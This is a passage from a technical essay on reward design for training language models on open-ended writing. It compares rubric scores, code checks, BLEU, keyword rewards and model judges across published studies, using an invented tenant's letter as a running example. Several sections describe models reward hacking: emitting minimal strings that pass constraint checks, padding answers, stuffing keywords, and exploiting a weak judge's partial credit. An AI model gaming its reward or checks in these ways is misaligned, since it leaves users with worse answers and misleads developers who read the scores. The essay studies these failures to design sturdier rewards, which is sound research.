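where α sets the weight of the overall score. If a function keeps crashing or timing out while scoring an answer, the answer fails that check. If a prompt has no working checks at all, the system drops s_c and divides by 1 + α instead, so a good answer can still earn the full reward.

During training, α falls linearly from 1 to 0 at step 800. Weng and colleagues reason that early answers differ widely in overall quality, while later ones differ mostly in details that the criteria measure better. They did not compare this schedule with any other.

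### Two letters, scored

Two invented drafts show how the formula behaves. Draft A covers nearly every point, including the advice to stay courteous because Reyes needs the reference. But it also gives her this sentence to copy: "You have stolen my money and I will see you in court." Draft B contains a short, polite request that cites the missed deadline, but is vague about how to use the photographs and when to go to court.

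| Requirement | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit, greeting, case number, phone number | four equal checks | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The landlord missed the 31 May deadline | 3 | yes | yes |
| The first step is a written request to the landlord | 3 | yes | yes |
| What to do if the landlord doesn't pay | 2 | yes | part |
| How to use the photographs | 2 | yes | part |
| Stay courteous, because of the reference | 2 | yes | yes |
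| No promise that she will win | 2 | yes | yes |
| Plain explanation of the small claims court | 1 | no | yes |
| **Rubric score** | | 14/15 = 0.93 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| **Code score** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall score** | | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Reward without the overall score** | | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| **Reward with α = 1** | | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Without the overall score, Draft A wins, because each question covers one item and Draft A contains almost all of them. A judge who reads the whole letter can see that the suggested sentence would probably make Reyes lose her reference, and the judge's overall score puts Draft B well ahead.

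Draft A leads by 1/15 on the rubric and trails by 0.5 on the overall score, so the ranking flips when α drops below 2/15 (about 0.13). On the schedule that Weng and colleagues used, this happens just after step 693, so training would favour the letter that defeats its own purpose for roughly the last hundred steps.

A defender of the verification position can reply that the developer can now check for this fault. If the developer adds the question "Is the suggested wording free of accusations?" with a weight of 2, Draft B leads by 0.94 to 0.91 without an overall score. That is fair, but somebody had to read Draft A to find the fault. A specification fixed before training can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of, and the next letter may undermine itself in some other way.

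### What each layer adds

Weng and colleagues first tested the layers on existing answers, using RewardBench 2, which measures how reliably a reward ranks better answers above worse ones. The overall score alone got 80.0 and the rubric alone got 77.0. Combining them gave 84.7, and adding code raised this to 85.1. Code helped most on questions about precise instructions, raising the result from 68.3 to 71.0. With a weaker judge model, the rubric alone got 72.2 and the overall score alone got 66.3, which suggests that written criteria help most when the judge is less capable.

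The increase to 84.7 does not measure the remainder, because the instructions for the overall score mention helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, which the rubric also partly covers. Some of the gain may come from averaging two imperfect estimates of the same qualities.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each version of the reward, with the same prompts and training budget. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. WritingBench tests writing, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, marked the answers.

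| Reward used in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork, a separate reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |

On writing, the narrow questions alone gained 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for the full reward and 2.8 when the same judge model gave marks out of ten. This is close to what the verification position predicts. However, WritingBench also uses criteria written for each prompt, which may favor a model trained on such criteria. The falling α also limits how much the overall score could add to the rubric.

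The last row is more favourable to the judgement position. Skywork, a holistic judge trained on comparisons between answers, raised the writing score by 8.3 points, slightly more than the rubric did, although IFEval fell by a point. The results of Viswanathan and colleagues look similar. An earlier Skywork model clearly beat their checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but made the trained model worse at following detailed constraints. So the weak result for "overall score only" reflects a general-purpose model asked for a mark out of ten, and doesn't show that holistic judging is weak in general.

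Human readers have checked fewer of these results. Three non-expert readers compared 150 pairs of answers from the DeepSeek model before and after training on the full reward, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 9%, and the rest were ties. Weng and colleagues did not ask readers to compare answers from models trained on different rewards.

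Code adds little to the averages because few requirements suit it, but it makes a large difference where it applies. One test used 100 prompts whose sampled answers differed in how many checks they passed. The answer that the judges alone ranked first passed every check 48.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% when the ranking included the code score.

Viswanathan and colleagues combine the two differently. For each checklist item, their system averages 25 scores from a judge model, each between 0 and 100. If a program can also test the item, the system counts the program's verdict as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score. Averaging makes sense when the program's test is only a proxy for the requirement. In one example, a garbled string of several languages passed the program's test for a Spanish translation, but the judge gave it 0. Averaging makes less sense when the program checks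 the requirement exactly. If a letter has 320 words and the limit is 300, the program correctly gives it 0, but a judge that mistakenly gives it 90 raises its score on that item to 45.

On FollowBench, removing the programs cut the result from 75.3% to 73.8%, and removing the judge cut it to 73.6%. But when training started from a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, the version without the programs did better, scoring 55.3% against 51.7%.

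In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To cover this remainder, the researchers added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, on whether the answer addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and suits the context. This item is much closer to a holistic judgment than to a narrow question.

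### When one failure should cost everything

Sadler's complaint about weighted sums, that strong items make up for weak ones, applies to training too, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents a serious case. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on medical questions, using an ordinary weighted sum of criteria. Its score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the training score as a correct decision about urgent care, and was much easier to include. The answers became four times as long.

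The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they combined them. Sorting them into groups, each of which counted only if every criterion in it held, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Their full method rewrites each group as a single description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which is still far below the untrained model. (Another model applied these criteria, so the figures are not clinicians' verdicts.)

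On writing tasks, by contrast, judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained on the ordinary sum. Compensation seems to do the most harm where one decision outweighs everything else. The Reyes letter is an example, because detail about photographs can't make up for bad advice about what to do first.

A stricter option is to set the whole reward to zero. *CARE* (2026) does this when an answer breaks any of the rules that the researchers add to block reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Penalties can also be partial. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) train models to write software tools. They give no reward if a program can't find the code and its description in the output,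 but only halve the judge's score if the two don't match.

Suppose Draft B ran to 304 words and so failed one check in four. Weng and colleagues' formula would lower its reward from 0.92 to 0.84, still above Draft A's 0.78. A rule that zeroed the reward for any failed check would put Draft B below Draft A. Zeroing can also remove the training signal, because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. If every draft runs slightly over the limit, they all score zero, however good or bad they are otherwise.

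It therefore makes sense to reserve zero for failures that ruin the work whatever its other merits, such as writing the letter in the wrong language or telling Reyes to give up a valid claim. Exceeding a word limit usually deserves a deduction instead, unless the letter has to fit a form that cuts off extra text. Grouping questions needs similar care. If the three questions about the deadline, the first step and the next step formed one all-or-nothing group, Draft B could lose 8 of its 15 points for being vague about when to go to court.

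### How much each requirement should count

A rubric's weights can be a poor guide to what the reward favours. In the Reyes example with α at 1, the code score makes up a third of the reward, so each of the four checks is worth 1/12, or 0.083. The recommendation to write to the landlord has the highest weight in the rubric, but it is worth 3/15 of a third, or 0.067. Leaving out the phone number would therefore lower the reward more than leaving out the main advice. If the word limit were the only check, it would account for a third of the reward at the start of training and half by the end.

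A developer can fix this by weighting checks and questions on one scale, then testing the weights on pairs of imperfect letters, such as one without the phone number and one without the recommendation. If the worse letter gets the higher reward, the weights need to change.

Even sensible weights don't fully control each criterion's influence, and vague criteria end up with less than the developer intended. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A judge's confidence that a letter mentions the missed deadline might average 0.95 when it does and 0.05 when it doesn't, a gap of 0.9. For courtesy, which is harder to assess, the averages might be 0.7 and 0.5, a gap of 0.2. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gap. The deadline then counts for 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and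 courtesy for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, a ratio of nearly seven to one instead of the intended three to two.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by dividing each one by its gap. On a dataset with known answers, this lowered the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. Capping how far any single criterion could separate two answers worked better.

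Criteria can also depend on one another. A letter might earn the point for explaining the small claims court without connecting the court to Reyes's case. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes mapping such dependencies and adjusting each criterion's score for the criteria it relies on before adding up the scores. For a list of seven questions, a developer can do much the same by hand, giving the point for the explanation only if the letter also covers what to do when the landlord doesn't pay.

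### Letting a program search for the checks

All of this assumes that a person or model can write the right checks on the first attempt. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) searches for them instead. It starts with model outputs labelled, for example, as correct or incorrect. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions meant to predict the label. The program then picks a promising set, calls the model to diagnose which outputs that set wrongly accepts or rejects, and calls it again to write up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the set that best matches the labels, choosing the smallest when several do about equally well. The final sets contained one to six functions.

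This is close to having a model draft many checks and comparing them with expert verdicts, and it often worked well. F1 combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs into a score out of 100. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the functions, F1 rose during the search from 29.4 to 81.5 on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, and from 55.6 to 96.4 on ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. These scores were measured on the same outputs that guided the search. On outputs from a different model, the functions scored 79.5 on IFBench and 74.3 on ComplexFuncBench.

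The other tests were competition mathematics (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), so none of the four involved open-ended writing or advice. The checks are also not entirely exact, because a language model first extracts the fields that the functions read, such as the final answer, and a correct function can still give a wrong result if the extraction is wrong. The best set for AIME also compares the final answer with a reference answer, but a letter of advice has no single correct answer to compare with.

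During the search, checks that some content was present became less common, while checks that parts of an output agree with each other became more common. Parts of Draft A disagree with each other, but a program can compare two numbers in a solution far more easily than it can detect that an insulting sentence contradicts advice to be courteous. To try the method on such letters, the service would first need advisers to label many of them as good or bad.

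## How far exact checks alone can go

If exact checks alone could train a model to write good letters, the verification position would clearly be right. Whether they can depends mostly on where the checks come from. When researchers derived the checks from the prompt alone, the models gamed them. Checks derived from a good answer to the same prompt have worked nearly as well as learned judges, and sometimes better, but a person or a model had to produce that answer first.

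### Checks taken from the prompt

A prompt like "Explain how vaccines work, using exactly five numbers" combines a request with a constraint. A program can count the numbers, but it can't assess the explanation. *LIFT* (2026) reports on training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based only on the constraints. An answer that met all of them earned 1, and any other answer earned 1/256. Over 390 training steps, the model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. One prompt combined a mathematics question with a demand for nested quotation marks. The model got full marks for an answer that began with a jumble of quotation marks and numbers.

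In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that much larger models fail in the same way on IFBench. Three model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average of 9.33 out of 10. With an added requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passes the check, but the judges gave it 2. Yoon and colleagues then trained five small model configurations on such checks alone. On average, the share of constraints met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while judged quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

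Their repair uses the model as it was before training. That model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints, and a program records the model's probability for each answer as a reply to the bare request. In training, an answer that passes at least one check earns a bonus if its probability lies between those two values. An answer above the upper value earns nothing, because rewarding high probability without a limit had produced repeated phrases. Quality then held at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction rose to only 34.64%, a gain less than half the size of the original one. The repair needs no judge, but it brings a neural network back into the reward, so a developer can no longer tell which answers will score well by reading the reward.

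Training on questions with checkable answers can also make a model much better at open-ended work, but in one study a learned reward model helped more. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on mathematics problems, with a program comparing final answers, raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model raised the score to 61.2, and it improved mathematics almost as much as the exact checks did (79.2 against 79.8 on one standard test).

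Much of the gap comes from the prompts rather than the exact checks. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the exact checks with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score reached only 34.3. They did not test exact checks on chat prompts because those prompts had no reference answers.

### Counting shared phrases

BLEU, a formula from research on machine translation, measures how much of an answer's wording also occurs in a reference answer. For each n from 1 to 4, a program finds pₙ, the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, counting a repeated sequence no more often than the reference contains it. The score is

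BLEU = B × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄),

where the weights w are usually 1/4 each. B is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c the answer's. An answer half as long as its reference therefore keeps only 37% of its score.

Researchers had long considered BLEU too crude for open-ended text. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared it with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references per prompt, written by other models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time. Agreement was about 77% for two learned reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. The quality of the reference mattered a lot. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

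They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with a reward model. The gap was also small on creative tasks, at 66.7 against 67.2. Two of the co-authors then compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, though they agreed with each other only moderately.

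### Keywords in the right order

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, wanted a reward that ignores incidental wording. They call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes reference answers to each prompt and lists the key points an answer must address. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text.

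During training, a program finds the keywords for each key point in the reference and in the new answer, keeping their order and any repeats. It then computes

content score = (1/M) × Σ LCS(Zₘ, Yₘ) / max(|Zₘ|, |Yₘ|),

where M is the number of key points, Zₘ is the list of keywords found in the reference for point m, and Yₘ is the list found in the new answer. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If there are several references, the best match counts for each key point.

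Suppose the reference letter to Ana Reyes says that her landlord "had 30 days, until 31 May, to return the deposit or send an itemised list". The keywords are "30 days", "31 May" and "itemised list". Four new letters might score as follows on this point:

| What the new letter says | Keywords found, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Your landlord missed the 31 May deadline for sending an itemised list. | 31 May, itemised list | 2/3 |
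| Your landlord owed you an itemised list by 31 May, 30 days after you left. | itemised list, 31 May, 30 days | 1/3 |
| Your landlord has another 30 days from 31 May to send an itemised list. | 30 days, 31 May, itemised list | 3/3 |
| The three keywords in the reference's order, three times over | nine matches | 3/9 |

The formula handles the last letter well. A simpler program that only checked whether each keyword was present would give it full marks. When Jiang and colleagues tried that simpler program on a 3-billion-parameter model, the model wrote long answers stuffed with keywords, and its benchmark average dropped from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it got with no content score. The formula does less well on the other rows, giving a third of the marks to a correct sentence in an unusual order and full marks to a false one.

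The other half of the reward covers style. GPT-4o-mini reads the reference and writes three to six short Python functions, with weights that add up to 1. The functions check whether the new answer resembles the reference in features such as length, number of paragraphs and use of headings. The reward is the average of the content and style scores. Programs can also measure finer features of prose, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) did with sentence length and semicolons.

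Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 prompts. The Instruct version had already been trained as an assistant, and the base version had not. The figures are averages over five open-ended benchmarks.

| Training method | From the base model | From the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 41.0 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | not reported |
| BLEU | 31.6 | not reported |
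| Imitating the references word by word | 36.3 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini judging with a rubric | 37.2 | not reported |
| Learned reward model | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 46.4 |

This is the best result so far for a weak reward language. RLVRR produced 110% of the reward model's gain, measured by the three-copy comparison proposed earlier with the random reward as the control, and it used no narrow or holistic judge during training. Preparing the references and checks cost about $21, and computing the reward added 0.71% to training time, compared with 8.28% for the reward model.

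BLEU did much worse here than in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, where it came close to a reward model and clearly beat imitation. Both groups started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model but used different prompts, references and benchmarks. Chang and colleagues also trained on the 5,000 prompts where the model's own answers had the lowest BLEU, which they found suited the method, while Jiang and colleagues sampled prompts at random. How well overlap rewards work seems to depend on such details.

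### Picking the better answer instead of writing one

Another way to get an exact check is to change the task. *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from existing datasets that list a preferred and a rejected answer. The model in training sees both answers in random order, reasons about them and picks A or B. A program compares the letter with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this change to the task verifiable multiple-choice reformulation, and the training method VMR-RLVR.

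A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 32.66 to 40.76, compared with 37.47 for training with a reward model alone. Training the model to assign higher probability to the preferred answers than to the rejected ones gave 33.77, so practice in comparing answers seems to have taught it something that the preference data alone did not. The benefit was much smaller for a model that doesn't reason before answering, which scored 38.42 compared with 37.92.

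The reward is very simple, but it doesn't score anything the policy writes for a reader. A model could learn to spot the better of two condolence letters without learning to write one. Models trained only on multiple choice also tend to write much shorter answers, a problem Zhang and colleagues left for future work. In the runs that produced these gains, a reward model still scored ordinary writing on some of the prompts, so the result supports mixing the two kinds of reward but doesn't show that exact checks are enough. The answer key is also a set of overall preferences, which the program can only reproduce.

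### Judgement before training

RLVRR depends on judgement too. Before training, when the reward was being specified, GPT-4o-mini decided what a good answer looked like, which points it had to cover and which words mattered. Open-ended tasks may therefore still need judgement, but the experiment shows that a model can exercise it in advance, one prompt at a time, and that a very weak reward language can express the results.

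That finding is still important. The arguments of Sibley and Polanyi make it hard to believe that anyone could write down what makes letters good in general, but RLVRR doesn't need a general rule, because each set of checks describes only a few good answers to one prompt. The checks are also fixed before training starts, so a developer can read the keywords first, try the false sentence about the deadline and discover that it gets full marks. The training loop has no judge for the policy to exploit. However, like any reward fixed in advance, this one misses faults that nobody foresaw, such as the accusation of theft in Draft A.

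Most of the gain also comes from the references rather than from how RLVRR scores them. Training the base model to imitate the references word by word raised its score from 11.6 to 36.3, which is 88% of RLVRR's improvement. The reward added the last 3.5 points. Jiang and colleagues have evidence that those points reflect better learning, since imitation matched the references more closely on the training prompts but not on new ones. A developer without good references should not expect anything close to the full gain.

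References also limit the content score, because a copy of the reference gets full marks and a better answer can't get more. If the reference letter didn't account for Reyes's need for her landlord's goodwill, a letter that did would score no higher on content. This hardly matters when a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters learns from a stronger one, as in these experiments, but it matters a great deal to a company training its best model, which has no stronger model to copy. The company could pay experts to write the references, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that for complex tasks this can cost more than collecting people's preferences.

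The benchmark results are also open to doubt. GPT-4.1-mini judged four of the five benchmarks, and because it is closely related to the model that wrote the references, it may favor the same style. On IFEval, which a program scores, RLVRR beat the reward model by 4.6 points when training started from the base model but by 1.2 when it started from the Instruct model. Blind ratings by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

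### Tests that pass wrong code

Exact checks work best on code, but even there they make mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public sets of programming tasks, where 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors don't average out like random noise, because the same wrong program passes every time.

Zhang preregistered the main predictions and measured how this affects training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred generated tests per problem. About 9% of the programs that the first copy wrote in training earned a reward but failed the larger set. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and found that 47.57% were actually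 wrong.

Many of the rest failed because the stricter tests were faulty. In one problem, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters. The expected answers came from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests require a wrong result, such as 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. In other cases, the problem statement didn't specify the behavior being tested, such as whether an empty expression counts as balanced. Checks built from a reference letter would also reproduce any mistakes in it.

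The gaps did surprisingly little harm. The first copy's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the second's, but the first copy scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two other models. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the weak tests seem to have passed existing kinds of error without training the models to make new ones. Zhang limits these conclusions to small models and short problems.

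Weak tests ruined the model in *LIFT* but barely mattered here. This is probably because a bug that slips past the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next, whereas ignoring the request in *LIFT* earns full marks on every prompt. If so, a developer should worry less about how many bad answers a check accepts than about whether a single trick gets past all the checks.

Looking for such gaps before training takes little effort. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. The count predicted well on which problems training would later reward wrong programs, and fixing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of those rewards. A developer could sample letters in the same way, but there is no stricter set of tests for letters, so a person or a model would have to read the ones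 that passed.

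## Using judges for narrow questions and how training exploits them

A model that reads the letters can also score them throughout training, one question at a time. Most people could tell whether a letter explains to Ana Reyes how to use her photographs, but no short program could. The main risk is that this judge will become less accurate as training changes the letters.

### From yes-or-no answers to a reward

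Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

R = (Σ₊ w_k·g_k + Σ₋ |w_k|·(1 − g_k)) / Σ |w_k|,

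where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, and the sum at the bottom covers them all. Three criteria for the Reyes letter might work as follows:

| Letter | Names the missed deadline (+3) | Explains how to use the photographs (+2) | Promises that she will win (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the deadline only | yes | no | no | 5/7 = 0.71 |
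| The same letter, with one mistake by the judge | yes | yes (wrong) | no | 7/7 = 1 |
| Names the deadline and promises a win | yes | no | yes | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Blank page | no | no | no | 2/7 = 0.29 |

A score of 0.29 for a blank page looks odd. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, avoids this by adding up the signed weights of the criteria that hold and dividing by the total of the positive weights alone. With this formula, the four letters score 0.6, 1, 0.2 and 0. The choice of formula often makes no difference in training. A common algorithm subtracts the average reward of all the answers to a prompt and divides by the spread of those rewards. Because one formula is a linear function of the other, both lead to the same update.

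Similarly, if the judge wrongly credits every letter in the batch with explaining the photographs, the mistake cancels out. But if it wrongly credits only one letter out of eight, training makes letters like that one more likely.

### How wrong credit builds up

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with downloadable weights), using the same rubrics and training settings. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training then scored the results with the same rubrics.

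To measure how much of the improvement was false, they had the model answer the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. Each time, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and all three members reject only the one with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

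| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |
| Best HealthBench score (21.4 before training) | 29.3, at step 200 | 31.9, at step 350 |
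| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Larger models were no safer. With the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. Once the model stops making real progress, it earns few new credits legitimately, so random mistakes make up a growing share of the new credits even if they occur at a constant rate. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they come from different rubrics and a different judge. The model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain after step 200, while the training judge's score kept rising.

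The panel also consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which weights recognising passes and recognising failures equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the panel, and the weak one was only four to six points worse. A developer who chose a judge on this test alone could easily pick the cheaper one, with no warning of what happened in training.

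### What the judges accept by mistake

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model explain each mistake and then sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. One criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, but the judge accepted a few relevant examples. For the Reyes letter, a judge might accept "your landlord missed the deadline" even if the criterion also requires the letter to say what the missed deadline entitles her to.

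In another 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. A letter that tells Reyes to keep her photographs safe might get credit for telling her to show them to the court, because that is presumably why she should keep them. Judges also gave credit for recommendations that lacked the reasons the criterion asked for.

The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, where the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic. "Landlords have a limited time to return deposits" is on the right topic but omits that the deadline for Reyes's landlord passed on 31 May.

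The grading instructions required every judge to answer yes only if all parts of a criterion held, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the partial credits. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were almost the same and barely changed during training.

All three types reward an answer for mentioning a point without addressing it properly. A model can easily exploit this by mentioning many points in one answer. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong judge. The increase with the strong judge was partly due to what the rubrics left out, which a better judge can't fix.

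### Judges and code on the same work

Computer tasks allow a direct comparison of programs and model judges because both can check the result. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as filling in a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. For each application they generated code that reads the final state directly from saved files, databases or the program's own interfaces. People then assessed 120 completed attempts. The code agreed with them on 113 attempts, and a model judge agreed with them on 95. On individual checklist items, the code agreed with them 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%.

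The judge's mistakes often involved agent errors that were hard to see on screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks nearly right in a screenshot but is plainly wrong in the file. The judge saw only screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, while the code could read the file. Some of the gap between the judge and the code therefore reflects access to information rather than quality of judgement, and a judge with the file's contents might have done much better.

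The selection of tasks also favoured code. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right two boxes. Most requirements in open-ended writing are of this kind.

Much of the code's lead over the judge came from using a model to find the code's errors. Before the comparison, Wei and colleagues ran 450 easy practice tasks and had both the code and a model assess each result. The two disagreed about 159 results, and the code was wrong in 76 of those cases. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of these errors. On the 120 attempts that people also assessed, the repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%, compared with 79% for the judge. Without the repairs, the code would have been only about six points ahead.

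*Aligning Autoresearch* divides the work in a similar way when an AI agent writes benchmark tasks. A program runs the agent's own solution and accepts the tasks only if that solution scores at least 0.9, which confirms that they can be solved. Model judges then review the tasks, and one found that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. The program's test can't detect this fault because a task with a leaked answer is still solvable.

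For a letter-writing service, this suggests using a judge to look for mistakes in the scoring code before training, and letting the code do the scoring wherever it can check the answer. An occasional mistake by the judge in a review wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but in training the policy may find the same mistake and exploit it thousands of times.

### When a cheap judge is good enough

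Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, financial and legal questions. Three frontier models marked the results. Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, captured on average 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison achieved. Judging a thousand medical tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with a frontier marker as the judge.)

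Agreement with the frontier models poorly predicted which judge would train the best model. On one HealthBench test, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did (F1 of 0.81 against 0.71), but the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok and 0.33 for the untrained model. Some of the difference between the two trained models may be luck, since there were no controlled repeats of the runs. Very bad judges did damage the models, however. One judge agreed with the frontier models about half the time, no better than chance, and the smallest model trained with it went from writing answers of about 800 tokens to about one.

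The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Plesner and colleagues' inexpensive judges include GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but not GPT-4o-mini, the weak one. At step 450, the model trained with the weak judge had still gained 62% as much on HealthBench as the model trained with the strong judge. Plesner and colleagues' cheapest option achieved 46% of the available gain on their own broader HealthBench test.

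Training time probably matters too. Plesner and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 100 steps, which may be too short for the damage to appear. Mahmoud and colleagues' model began to do worse on HealthBench only after step 200, with a similar number of prompts per step and twice as many answers to each. Plesner and colleagues say that their results may not extend to longer training, and that they did not test specifically for exploitable errors. But they found that answers to the financial and legal questions roughly doubled in length or more with every judge, nearly reaching the 5,000-token limit, and the added text could be useful detail or padding.

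### Random errors and errors a policy can cause

Cheap judges may succeed because their mistakes are random and cancel out. Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the letter says. It credits 80% of the criteria that a letter meets and 20% of those it doesn't, so the average credit is 0.2 + 0.6t, where t is 1 if the letter meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Better letters still score higher on average. The mistakes slow learning, but the policy can't learn to exploit them.

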